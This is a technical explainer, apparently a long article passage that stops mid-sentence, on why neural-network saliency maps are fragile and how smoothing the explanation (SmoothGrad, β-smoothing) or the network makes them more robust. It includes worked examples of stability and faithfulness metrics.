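# Making saliency maps robust by smoothing: smoothing the explanation compared with smoothing the network

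## Saliency maps, why they break, and the two places to smooth

A saliency map gives each input feature of a neural network a score for how strongly it influences the network's output. For a network that classifies images, the features are pixels, so people usually view the map as an image that is bright where the influence is large. Researchers also call it an attribution or an explanation map. In a typical use, a network labels a pathology image malignant, and a doctor consults the map to see which part of the tissue mattered for the label, perhaps to decide where to take a biopsy.

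From 2017 onwards, researchers reported that an imperceptible change to an image can completely rearrange its saliency map while the predicted class stays the same. There are two kinds of remedy. One smooths the explanation by computing the map differently, and leaves the deployed network unchanged. The other smooths the network itself, usually by training it differently, so that ordinary maps of it are more stable. Explaining why either should work requires the definitions of the basic maps and a little geometry.

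### From class score to map

An image classifier gives each class a class score for a given input. Most classifiers finish with a softmax, which turns the raw scores S₁, S₂, … into probabilities exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ), and papers differ on whether they take the class score before or after the softmax. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw score. The reason they gave, for a related technique, was that a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, allow either. Below, S(x) is the raw score of the predicted class for the input x unless the text says otherwise.

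The simplest map starts from a linear model, S(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight directly gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear. Close to one particular image, though, a first-order (straight-line) approximation holds, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score. They make up the gradient map:

h(x) = ∇S(x), with entries hᵢ(x) = ∂S/∂xᵢ

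A large entry marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and, for colour images, kept the largest channel value at each pixel. The whole map takes very little compute because it needs only one backward pass through the network.

The score can be sensitive to a pixel that contributes nothing to it, because a pixel with a value of zero can still have a large derivative. Gradient × Input therefore multiplies each pixel's derivative by its value, hᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. For a linear model, this product is exactly the pixel's contribution to the score.

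Both maps use the gradient only at the input, which can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is the non-linearity in most of the networks discussed here. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient map and Gradient × Input both give x no credit, although only x could have moved the output from 0 to 1.

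Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, collects the derivatives along the straight line from a baseline x′ (for images, often an all-black picture) to the input:

hᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The integral is therefore ½, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change. In general, the scores of all features add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral, with one gradient computation at each point.

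### What the early experiments found

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, called an interpretation fragile if an image can be changed so that it looks the same to a person and gets the same predicted label, but has a substantially different map. They used 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and the pre-trained network SqueezeNet. They tested the gradient map, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. They compared maps by the rank correlation of the pixel scores and by the overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change. In a 224-by-224 image, those pixels are the top 2 per cent.

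When random noise moved every pixel up or down by 8 units on a scale from 0 to 255 (about 3 per cent of the range), on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three methods. Perturbations of the same size designed to disturb the map had a far larger effect, without changing the label or, for the most part, the confidence. In one case, the network correctly labelled an image as a trailer truck, but the map's focus shifted to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, but it was still vulnerable.

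The figure for random noise needs some care because top-1,000 overlap is a strict measure that counts speckle as failure. Ghorbani and colleagues note in an appendix that random noise disturbed only local pockets of the maps and did not substantially change their overall shape. This is a different problem from a map moving from a truck to a cloud.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) report that such a shift can go beyond spoiling the original map and impose any map one chooses. They ran 100 trials for each of six explanation methods on VGG-16, a standard image network. In each trial they drew two ImageNet pictures at random, took the map of one as the target, and perturbed the other until its map resembled that target. A picture of a dog, still recognisably the same picture, ended up with the explanation of a cat. In another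 demonstration, the map spelled out a sentence saying that it had been manipulated. The predicted class stayed the same in every trial, and the network's output typically changed by only about a thousandth.

The six methods were the gradient map, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and three that change how information travels backwards through the network. Guided backpropagation discards negative parts of the gradient during the backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. Pattern attribution multiplies the network's weights by learned patterns before running an ordinary backward pass. All six could be manipulated. Dombrowski and colleagues got comparable results for the gradient map on three other architectures (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121), so the problem is not specific to VGG-16.

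These attacks were deliberate and relied on computing with the network's internals, but random noise can also change saliency maps. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) added Gaussian noise to the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the input range. Noise of about this size lowered accuracy comparatively little but affected the maps more. For a plain ReLU network, the average correlation between the original map and the map of the noisy image was as follows:

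| Method | Mean correlation with the original map |
|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.32 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 |

A high stability score isn't enough to recommend a saliency method, because a map that ignored the network altogether would be perfectly stable. Wang and colleagues left guided backpropagation out of their study because its maps may not be sensitive to the model.

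The weakness seems to extend beyond images. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) lists a 2024 conference paper by Li and colleagues titled *Graph neural network explanations are fragile*.

All of this concerns changes to the input. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues distinguish such input manipulation from model manipulation, where someone alters the network instead of the input so that it keeps its outputs on ordinary data but produces the map they want. A lender might do this to hide that a credit model relies on race or sex. The smoothing methods discussed here are meant to counter input manipulation and plain noise.

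### Why the map can turn while the score stays put

The class score can be treated as height above the input space, which has one dimension for every pixel. This landscape is the decision surface, while the decision boundary is the line across which the predicted class changes. Wang and colleagues draw both for a ReLU network with two inputs, using contour lines for the score and colours for the two predictions. Neighbouring inputs get similar saliency maps where the surface is even, but they can get quite different ones if they sit on either side of a ridge. An input can be far from any decision boundary and still be next to a ridge, so a small change to the input can alter its map substantially without changing the prediction.

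Dombrowski and colleagues made the point precise in 2019. The inputs with the same score as x form a contour through x. For an image with d pixel values, this contour has d − 1 dimensions, so there are many directions in which to move along it without changing the score. The gradient points in the direction of steepest ascent, so it is perpendicular to the contour. Apart from its length, the gradient map at x is therefore the direction the contour faces at x. A short step along the contour hardly changes that direction if the contour is nearly flat, but turns it through a large angle if the contour bends sharply, even though the score stays the same.

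Moving a distance s along a circle of radius r turns the perpendicular by s/r radians, so a tighter bend turns it more. With s = 0.1, the turn is about 6 degrees if the radius is 1 and about 57 degrees if the radius is 0.1. A (d − 1)-dimensional contour has d − 1 principal curvatures, which measure how sharply it bends in different directions, and the largest determines the worst-case turn.

The curvature of S is described by its Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives ∂²S/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. A small step δ changes the gradient by approximately Hδ. Ghorbani and colleagues used this to argue that high-dimensional inputs make saliency maps more fragile. They considered a network with a single unit, S(x) = g(w·x). If every pixel moves by ε in the worst direction, the relative change in each feature's saliency score is proportional to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum tends to grow with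 the number of pixels, even when the length of w is fixed. Consistent with this, their CIFAR-10 images, which have fewer pixels, were harder to attack than their ImageNet images.

The single unit leaves something out, however. The fractional change is the same for every feature, so the map grows or shrinks as a whole and its pattern does not alter. Turning it takes at least two units. The 2020 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues contains just such a network, with two inputs:

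S(x) = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2) + ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/√2)

At the point (0.700, −0.714), only the second ReLU is active. The gradient is (0.71, −0.71), so both features matter equally. At (0.707, −0.700), less than 0.02 away, both ReLUs are active and the gradient is (1.41, 0), so the second feature has zero saliency. The score is 1.000 at both points.

### The 2019 bound, and why ReLU breaks it

The jump in this example comes from the sharp corner of the ReLU. The softplus function rounds that corner off:

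softplusᵦ(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + exp(βz))

With a large β, softplus is almost a ReLU, and a smaller β makes the corner rounder. Its second derivative peaks at z = 0, where it equals β/4.

Take a network with softplus in place of ReLU, and scale its gradient map to length one, n(x) = ∇S(x)/‖∇S(x)‖, which leaves the relative scores of the pixels alone. For two nearby inputs p and q on the same contour, Dombrowski and colleagues proved in 2019 that

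‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λₘₐₓ| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q)

Here λₘₐₓ is the largest principal curvature in the neighbourhood, d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path between the two inputs along the contour, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights.

The proof first bounds the Hessian by β times a sum of products of the layers' weight norms. It then divides by the length of the gradient, because a contour's curvature equals the second derivative along it divided by the slope across it. Finally, it adds up the turning along the path. Because of the division, the theorem requires the gradient's length to stay above some positive constant. Where the score is almost flat, a small disturbance can change the gradient's direction a lot.

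The bound's numerical value is probably of little use for a deep network. Two vectors of length one never differ by more than 2, so the bound adds no information once βC · d(p, q) exceeds 2, and C multiplies weight norms layer by layer. The path between the two images also runs along the contour, and on a crumpled contour it can be much longer than a straight line. Two images that look identical may therefore be far apart by the theorem's measure of distance. The value of β also has no meaning on its own, because Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2020 that changing β and rescaling some weights and biases to match can give exactly the same function. The theorem is still useful because it shows that, with the weights fixed, a smaller β lowers the limit on how far the map can turn.

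As β goes to infinity, the softplus becomes a ReLU and βC also goes to infinity. This matches the geometry of a ReLU network, whose contours are flat pieces joined at kinks. At a kink, the perpendicular to the contour changes direction over zero distance, so the curvature there can't be finite.

The change in the map can be finite even when the bound is infinite. For ReLU networks, the 2020 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues replaces curvature with a count of kinks. If the score is constant along the path, the squared change in the unscaled gradient map is at most the number of kinks the path crosses times the product of the layers' squared weight norms. The same paper also gives a bound that doesn't require a constant score. For a twice-differentiable network, the gradient map changes by at most the largest Hessian norm times the length of the path. So there are two things to reduce, the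 curvature that affects the map and the weights that contribute to it.

### Where smoothing can enter

An attribution rule, such as the gradient or Integrated Gradients, takes a network and an input and produces a saliency map. Smoothing can enter this process at three points.

| Intervention | What changes | What stays untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Average several maps | The final map, now a mean over maps of slightly different inputs | The deployed network, its predictions and the attribution rule |
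| Compute the map on a softened copy | The network that the rule works on, a copy with softplus in place of ReLU | The deployed network, which still makes the predictions, the input and the attribution rule |
| Change the deployed network | The decision surface, usually through training, and possibly the predictions | The input and the attribution rule |

Averaging the map over noisy copies of the input is called SmoothGrad, and computing it from a softened copy of the network is called β-smoothing. Both smooth the explanation, and both work on a network that somebody else has already trained. Smoothing the network means changing the deployed network itself. This requires access to the training process and a budget for it, and Wang and colleagues remark that people who want robust explanations are not always willing to pay for training. Some researchers have worked on both approaches. The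 2019 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues smoothed only the explanation and left training for future work, which most of the same people took up a year later.

Where to smooth depends partly on what one thinks went wrong. Ghorbani and colleagues insist that their attacks do not show that the maps are broken. The gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input, both before and after the perturbation. The two maps differ because the network behaves differently around the two inputs. On this view, the natural fix is to change the network, and they suggested training methods that limit its non-linearity.

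Smoothing the explanation leaves the network unchanged and replaces the exact sensitivity at a single point with something steadier, either an average over a neighbourhood or the sensitivity of a smoother function. This may be more useful to the doctor with the pathology image, since the decision to take a biopsy doesn't depend on the effect of an infinitesimal change in one pixel. But the result is no longer the gradient of the deployed network at that image. If the network itself is smoothed, the map and the prediction come from the same function, though it may not be the one the hospital validated.

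## Measuring the stability and faithfulness of a map before changing anything

Smoothing the explanation or the network can make a saliency map more stable, but it can also make the map describe the network less accurately. To detect these effects, we first need to measure the stability and faithfulness of the original network's ordinary maps. Stability measures compare an image's map with the map of a slightly changed copy. Faithfulness measures compare a map with how the network responds to changes in its input, which are usually larger than those used to test stability.

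### Random noise and worst-case search

A tester can choose the slightly changed copy at random or search for the most damaging one. Random noise imitates accidents, such as noise from a camera sensor, while a search imitates an attacker. Ghorbani and colleagues wrote the search as an optimisation problem, which is to find the perturbation δ that maximises

D(h(x), h(x + δ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel and the predicted class unchanged

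Here D is some measure of the difference between two maps. Their program took 300 small steps from the original image, each in the direction that increased D, and returned the image with the largest D among those that kept their label. Finding that direction takes second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. They therefore computed the direction with softplus in place of ReLU, then tested the resulting image on the original network.

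Random sampling can miss what such a search finds. Suppose a map is sensitive to movement in only one direction of the input space. In d dimensions, a random step typically has only about 1/√d of its length in that direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a random step causes about 1.8 per cent of the change that an equally long step in the sensitive direction would cause. For a 224-by-224 colour image, the figure is about 0.26 per cent. The most damaging of 50 random steps causes only two or three times as much change as a typical one. Real networks can be sensitive in many directions, so the gap may be smaller.

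*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) treats a badly changed map as a rare event among the images close to the original. If one nearby image in 100,000 had such a map, 50 random draws would have about a 1-in-2,000 chance of finding one. The paper replaces random sampling with two methods that need only the network's outputs and the maps. To find the worst case, it uses a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of perturbed images, recombines and mutates those whose maps differ most from the original map, and penalises any that change the predicted class. To estimate how common bad maps are, it uses subset simulation, which breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. A chance of 1 in 100,000 becomes five successive chances of 1 in 10, each of which can be estimated from a modest sample.

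The largest change in the map over a random sample of perturbations is a lower bound on the worst case. A large value shows that the map is unstable, but a small one shows only that noise of that kind does little harm, and an attack might still change the map substantially. A failed attack doesn't prove stability either, because a better search might succeed. Only a certificate, which is a proved upper bound on the change, can rule out a larger one.

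The terms used in the literature make it easy to overlook the difference between random noise and worst-case perturbations. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) call an image "adversarially perturbed" when they have only added Gaussian noise to it. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark of explanations for document-processing models, defines maximum sensitivity over a whole neighbourhood but estimates it with uniform random noise. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, uses 10 random perturbations per image and states that the result is not an exact worst-case bound.

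### Comparing two maps

Let u be the original map and v the map of the changed image, each with n scores. These are the usual ways to compare them:

- Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels in u that are also among the k highest in v. The order within the top k makes no difference, and neither does anything below it.
- Spearman's rank correlation replaces every score with its rank and correlates the ranks. A change of order among nearly irrelevant pixels counts as much as one at the top.
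- Pearson correlation is Σ(uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √(Σ(uᵢ − ū)² · Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²), where ū and v̄ are the mean scores.
- Cosine distance is 1 − u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which depends only on the angle between the two maps.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the means μ, variances σ² and covariance σᵤᵥ of the two maps inside a small window, 7 by 7 pixels in the work of Dombrowski and colleagues, and averages over all windows. Apart from small constants that stabilise the division, the value for one window is (2μᵤμᵥ)(2σᵤᵥ) / ((μᵤ² + μᵥ²)(σᵤ² + σᵥ²)).
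- Mean squared error is (1/n)Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)². The Euclidean distance ‖u − v‖ is the square root of the same sum without the division by n.

The table compares the map (5, 4, 1, 0, 0) of a five-pixel image with three other maps, the last of which is the same map multiplied by 10. The SSIM values use all five pixels as a single window and leave out the constants in the SSIM formula.

| Measure | (4, 5, 0, 1, 0) | (5, 0, 1, 4, 0) | (50, 40, 10, 0, 0) |
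|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 intersection | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Rank correlation | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1.0 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.91 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| Cosine distance | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0 |
| SSIM | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Mean squared error | 0.8 | 6.4 | 680.4 |
| Euclidean distance | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.3 |

The Pearson correlations are calculated from the unscaled maps, which each have a mean of 2. Subtracting the mean turns the original into (3, 2, −1, −2, −2) and the first comparison map into (2, 3, −2, −1, −2). Their products add up to 20 and the squares for each map add up to 22, so the correlation is 20/22 = 0.91. For the second comparison map, it is 6/22 = 0.27. The first comparison map only swaps neighbours in the ranking, so most people would call it the same explanation, yet its rank correlation is 0.66.

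Multiplying the map by 10 doesn't affect the first four measures, but it makes scores on the other three much worse. Researchers therefore often normalise the maps first. Dombrowski and colleagues add up the absolute values over the three colour channels and rescale each map so that its scores sum to 1, which makes the original and its tenfold copy identical. This suits a user who views heat maps with automatic brightness, but it hides changes in the network's sensitivity. If a gradient map is ten times as large, the network has become ten times as sensitive to every pixel. Taking absolute values also hides changes of sign.

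Most of these measures compare each pixel only with the one at the same position, so they can penalise small displacements heavily. Shifting the original map one place to the right, to (0, 5, 4, 1, 0), lowers the Pearson correlation to 0.18, which is below the 0.27 for (5, 0, 1, 4, 0), where an important pixel has moved two places. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, found this kind of displacement in a weather-forecasting network. Noise moved the salient regions to nearby places, visibly altering the map while the prediction changed by only about 1 per cent. Max pooling is one possible cause, because it sends the gradient back only to the largest value in each small window, and noise can change which value is largest.

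The method uses an optimal transport distance, which accounts for how far each bit of the map has to move. If each move is weighted by the square of its distance and each map sums to 1, the shifted map scores 1.0 and (5, 0, 1, 4, 0) scores 1.4, so the order reverses.

### From pairs of maps to a sensitivity score

To describe a whole neighbourhood of an image, one has to combine many comparisons. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define maximum sensitivity as the largest change in the map within a radius r:

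SENSₘₐₓ(x, r) = max ‖h(y) − h(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with a mean. The local Lipschitz estimate divides each change in the map by the distance that the input moved before taking the maximum:

L(x, r) = max ‖h(y) − h(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖ over the same neighbourhood

According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola were among the first to propose a formal stability metric for saliency maps, in 2018.

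Dividing by the distance between the images can change which perturbation counts as the worst. Suppose (4, 5, 0, 1, 0) comes from an image 0.1 away from the original and (5, 0, 1, 4, 0) from one 0.5 away. The maximum sensitivity is 5.7, from the second map, but the Lipschitz estimate is 2.0/0.1 = 20, from the first, since the second gives 5.7/0.5, or about 11.

Maximum sensitivity is at most r times the true Lipschitz value, but the Lipschitz value can be unbounded in a ReLU network. In the two-unit network described earlier, the gradient changed by a vector of length 1 over a distance of about 0.016, a ratio of about 64. As the points move closer to the kink, the ratio grows without bound, while the change stays at 1. This is part of why Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity.

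The estimate uses 50 random points, with no pixel moving by more than 0.1, after every map is scaled to unit length. For Gradient × Input, the average over 50 images was 1.15 on CIFAR-10 and 1.16 on ImageNet. Two unit-length maps that far apart have a cosine similarity of only about 0.34, so even random sampling revealed serious instability.

Newer variants mostly change the denominator or the scale. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes relative measures that compare the change in the map with the change in the input, the network's internal representation or its raw output. The output version is useful when the perturbation changes the network's output a lot, since the map should then change somewhat too. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) converts the expected change under small, non-adversarial noise into a score on which 1 means no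 change. The scale is convenient, but the score measures average behaviour, not resistance to attack.

### Why stability is never enough, and how to measure faithfulness

A method that returned the same map, (5, 4, 1, 0, 0), for every image would have a maximum sensitivity of zero. Yeh and colleagues treat sensitivity as only a partial measure for this reason, as does *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020). Any report of a map's stability should therefore also include a measure of its faithfulness.

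Yeh and colleagues' own faithfulness measure is infidelity. It checks whether the map correctly predicts how the class score changes when someone subtracts a perturbation I from the input:

INFD(x) = E[(I·h(x) − (S(x) − S(x − I)))²]

I·h(x) is the map's predicted drop in the score, and S(x) − S(x − I) is the actual drop. E averages the squared error over perturbations the tester chooses, and a lower average is better.

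Using infidelity means assuming that the chosen perturbations are the ones that matter. Yeh and colleagues proved that this choice also determines which map scores best. If one pixel at a time is changed by a vanishingly small amount, the gradient map is best. If one pixel at a time is set to zero, the best map is one that records the effect of each removal. If the whole image is replaced with a baseline in one step, any map with the completeness property of Integrated Gradients is best. For photographs, they propose removing square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses little information while their neighbours remain.

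They also tested infidelity against human judgement. Sixteen people used saliency maps to judge whether a network that distinguished birds from frogs was relying on the picture or on a caption beside it. They were right 47 per cent of the time with the gradient map, 50 per cent with SmoothGrad, 53 per cent with Integrated Gradients and 88 per cent with a map designed to minimise infidelity. The infidelity scores rank the maps in the same order. However, only the last map was clearly better than guessing, and the test suited it unusually well because its perturbations removed exactly the picture half or the caption half of the input.

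Pixel deletion, or pixel flipping, needs only the ranking of the pixels. The tester replaces them one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the class score after each step. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones the network relies on, the class score falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test adds pixels to an empty image in the same order, so a large area is better. Both tests assume that the network's response to a partly erased image reveals how it handled the whole image. One variant retrains the network on the erased images to avoid artefacts from unfamiliar inputs, but it then tests a different network from the one in use.

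The five-pixel example illustrates both measures. Suppose the network is linear, S(x) = 5x₁ + 4x₂ + x₃, and every pixel equals 1, so the score is 10 and the map (5, 4, 1, 0, 0) is exactly right. For infidelity, we set one randomly chosen pixel to zero, after rescaling each map by the factor that minimizes its infidelity, as Yeh and colleagues do. For deletion, we add up the six scores from the full image to the empty one, averaging over the possible orders when pixels tie.

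| Map | Infidelity | Sum of scores under deletion |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 4, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 16 |
| (4, 5, 0, 1, 0) | 0.8 | 18.5 |
| (5, 0, 1, 4, 0) | 5.2 | 26 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) | 4.4 | 30 |

The two measures rank the last two maps in opposite orders. The uniform map scores better on infidelity because (5, 0, 1, 4, 0) gives a 4 to an irrelevant pixel and nothing to one worth 4, which makes the squared errors large. On deletion, (5, 0, 1, 4, 0) scores better because it still puts the most important pixel first in the removal order. Since the measures can conflict even on a linear function of five variables, it is not surprising when they conflict on deep networks.

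A cruder check is to randomise some of the network's weights and see whether the map changes, as it should if it depends on what the network has learned. Yeh and colleagues randomised the final layer of a ResNet-50 and found a rank correlation of 0.17 between the gradient maps before and after, or 0.57 when they took absolute values first. The result of the check can therefore depend on a processing step that many papers mention only briefly.

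### A baseline on CIFAR-10

The correlations given earlier for five saliency methods on CIFAR-10 all came from one level of Gaussian noise. For the gradient map, Dombrowski and colleagues also list the results at two lower levels. Their network classified 85.75 per cent of the clean test images correctly, and its maps changed as follows:

| Noise level (σ as a share of the input range) | σ on a scale of 0 to 255 | Mean Pearson correlation |
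|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.57 |
| 0.025 | 6.4 | 0.32 |

Accuracy fell comparatively little over the whole range. Huang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that two maps are consistent if their Pearson correlation is above 0.6 and inconsistent if it is below 0.4. By that standard, noise with a standard deviation of about 6 brightness levels is enough to turn the average gradient map into a different explanation.

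These figures show the effect of random noise, since nobody searched for a damaging direction. The network was also unusually fragile because it was trained without weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights. The averages cover the complete test set, including any images whose predicted class changed under the noise. In a repeat measurement, it would be better to report those images separately, since the map may be right to change when the prediction does.

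### How far to trust the measures

Evaluation papers from 2025 and 2026 raise more concerns about faithfulness measures than about stability measures. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that insertion, deletion and two related removal tests usually rank saliency methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that can beat leading methods on existing metrics. The review attributes this weakness to the perturbed images, which may not resemble the training images. A drop in the network's score may then reflect the image's unfamiliarity rather than the importance of the missing pixels.

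Researchers have not agreed on a fix. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, and runs the evaluation with two ways of perturbing pixels to see how much the scores depend on that choice. It uses 1,000 images for this but only 100 for stability, because of the computation required. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which evaluates explanations of a model's uncertainty, concludes that faithfulness should not be the only criterion.

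Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recommend publishing the assumptions behind a map alongside it. They cite a study of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, even without noise. The record of a baseline measurement should include the size and type of the perturbation, the number of samples, the normalisation and whatever replaces a deleted pixel. Changing any of these between the "before" and "after" measurements could produce an apparent improvement.

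Whether smoothing makes a map more or less faithful depends on how faithfulness is defined. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes matching the network's gradient from matching its output. If faithfulness means matching the gradient at the exact input, the plain gradient map is perfect by definition and averaging can only make it worse. If it means predicting how larger changes to the input affect the output, a smoothed map can be more faithful, and Yeh and colleagues found lower infidelity after modest smoothing in most of their tests. Tadesse and colleagues also note that different tasks call for different properties. Someone auditing a model for compliance needs faithfulness most, while someone asking what would happen in a slightly different case may be better served by a robust map that captures the broader trend.

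## Smoothing the explanation by averaging maps over noisy inputs

Averaging the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image reduces the influence of any single map. SmoothGrad is the standard way to do this, and it requires access to the network's gradients.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) developed *SmoothGrad* to reduce visual noise in saliency maps, not to defend against attacks. Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled, with bright pixels in places that seem meaningless to people. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply with very small changes to the image. To check, they varied one photograph along a short line in input space. The images at the two ends looked identical, and the network classified every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially. They concluded that a local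 average of the derivatives would be more meaningful than their value at any one point.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" also acknowledges that the speckle may be accurate and the network may really rely on scattered pixels. In that case, averaging removes accurate information. Two years later, Dombrowski and colleagues found that SmoothGrad also resists manipulation.

### The procedure

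1. Run the network on the original image and note the predicted class. Use this class for every map, even if the network classifies some of the noisy copies differently.
2. Make a noisy copy by adding to every pixel value a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Compute the gradient map of the chosen class score at the noisy copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N maps.
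5. Average the N maps pixel by pixel, keeping the signs.

As a formula, with h for the gradient map and ξᵢ for the i-th noise pattern:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ h(x + ξᵢ), with ξᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The same method works when h is another attribution rule. Smilkov and colleagues applied it to Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, and both gave more coherent maps. Averaging takes N backward passes instead of one. As N grows, the averaged gradient map converges to the exact gradient map of a blurred version of the class score.

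### The noise level

Practitioners usually give σ as a percentage of the difference between the image's largest and smallest pixel values. Smilkov and colleagues recommended 10 to 20 per cent, which seemed to make the map clearer without losing the structure of the image. They chose this range by eye, using photographs and the image network Inception v3, and noted that the best level varied between images.

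This noise has a standard deviation of about 25 to 51 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, whereas 6 levels were enough to wreck the average gradient map in the CIFAR-10 baseline. SmoothGrad's noisy copies also lie in a shell far from the original image, because Gaussian noise on d pixel values has a length of about σ√d, with little variation. For a 224-by-224 colour image with a range of 1, noise of 10 per cent has a length of about 39. An attack that moves every pixel by 8 levels out of 255 has a length of about 12, so hardly any of SmoothGrad's samples are as close to the original as the attacked image is.

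*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) reports that noise at this level, 10 to 20 per cent, moves images across the decision boundary and significantly reduces accuracy. The paper suggests that this is part of why SmoothGrad works, because the class score is steepest near the boundary and the copies there contribute the strongest signal. That explanation remains a hypothesis, but these label changes do mean that a SmoothGrad map at the recommended setting partly describes images that the network would label as something else.

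The effect of σ is easiest to see in the one-variable function used earlier, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its slope is 1 up to x = 1 and 0 afterwards, so its SmoothGrad score at x is the probability that the noisy input falls below 1.

| σ | Score at x = 0 | Score at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

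With moderate noise, x gets a nonzero score at x = 2, where the plain gradient is zero. With σ = 10, the two inputs get almost the same score even though the function is rising at one and flat at the other. The map is then very stable, mainly because it hardly depends on the input.

### The number of maps

The average over N random maps typically differs from the average over infinitely many by s/√N at each pixel, where s is the spread of that pixel's score across single noisy maps. This error is 0.32s with 10 maps and 0.14s with 50. Halving it takes four times as many maps, which fits the diminishing returns that Smilkov and colleagues saw in their pictures.

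Whether 0.14 of the spread is small enough depends on how strongly the single maps fluctuate. Suppose the noise in one map has ten times the variance of the underlying average map across its pixels. Two SmoothGrad maps of the same image, made with fresh noise each time, then have an expected correlation of about 1/(1 + 10/N):

| N | Sampling error as a share of s | Correlation between two runs |
|---|---|---|
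| 1 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.95 |

Because SmoothGrad adds random noise, two runs on the same image can produce maps different enough to fail a stability test. Anyone comparing the maps of an original and a perturbed image should either use the same N noise patterns for both or first measure how much two runs on the original differ.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved how many maps are enough. Let G be the greatest length the gradient can have, d the number of input features and C a constant whose value they leave open. SmoothGrad is within ε of its limit, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

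N ≥ C · (G/ε)² · ln(d/δ)

The factor (G/ε)² reflects the same square-root law. The number of features enters the bound only through a logarithm. With δ = 0.05, going from 15 features to the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image multiplies the bound by 2.6.

They proved a similar result for C-LIME, a simplified version of the popular explanation method LIME. C-LIME doesn't use gradients. It evaluates the network at Gaussian-perturbed copies of the input, fits a linear function to the outputs by least squares and presents the fitted weights as the explanation. In the limit of many samples, C-LIME and SmoothGrad give exactly the same map. For a noisy copy a of the input, the score of feature i is

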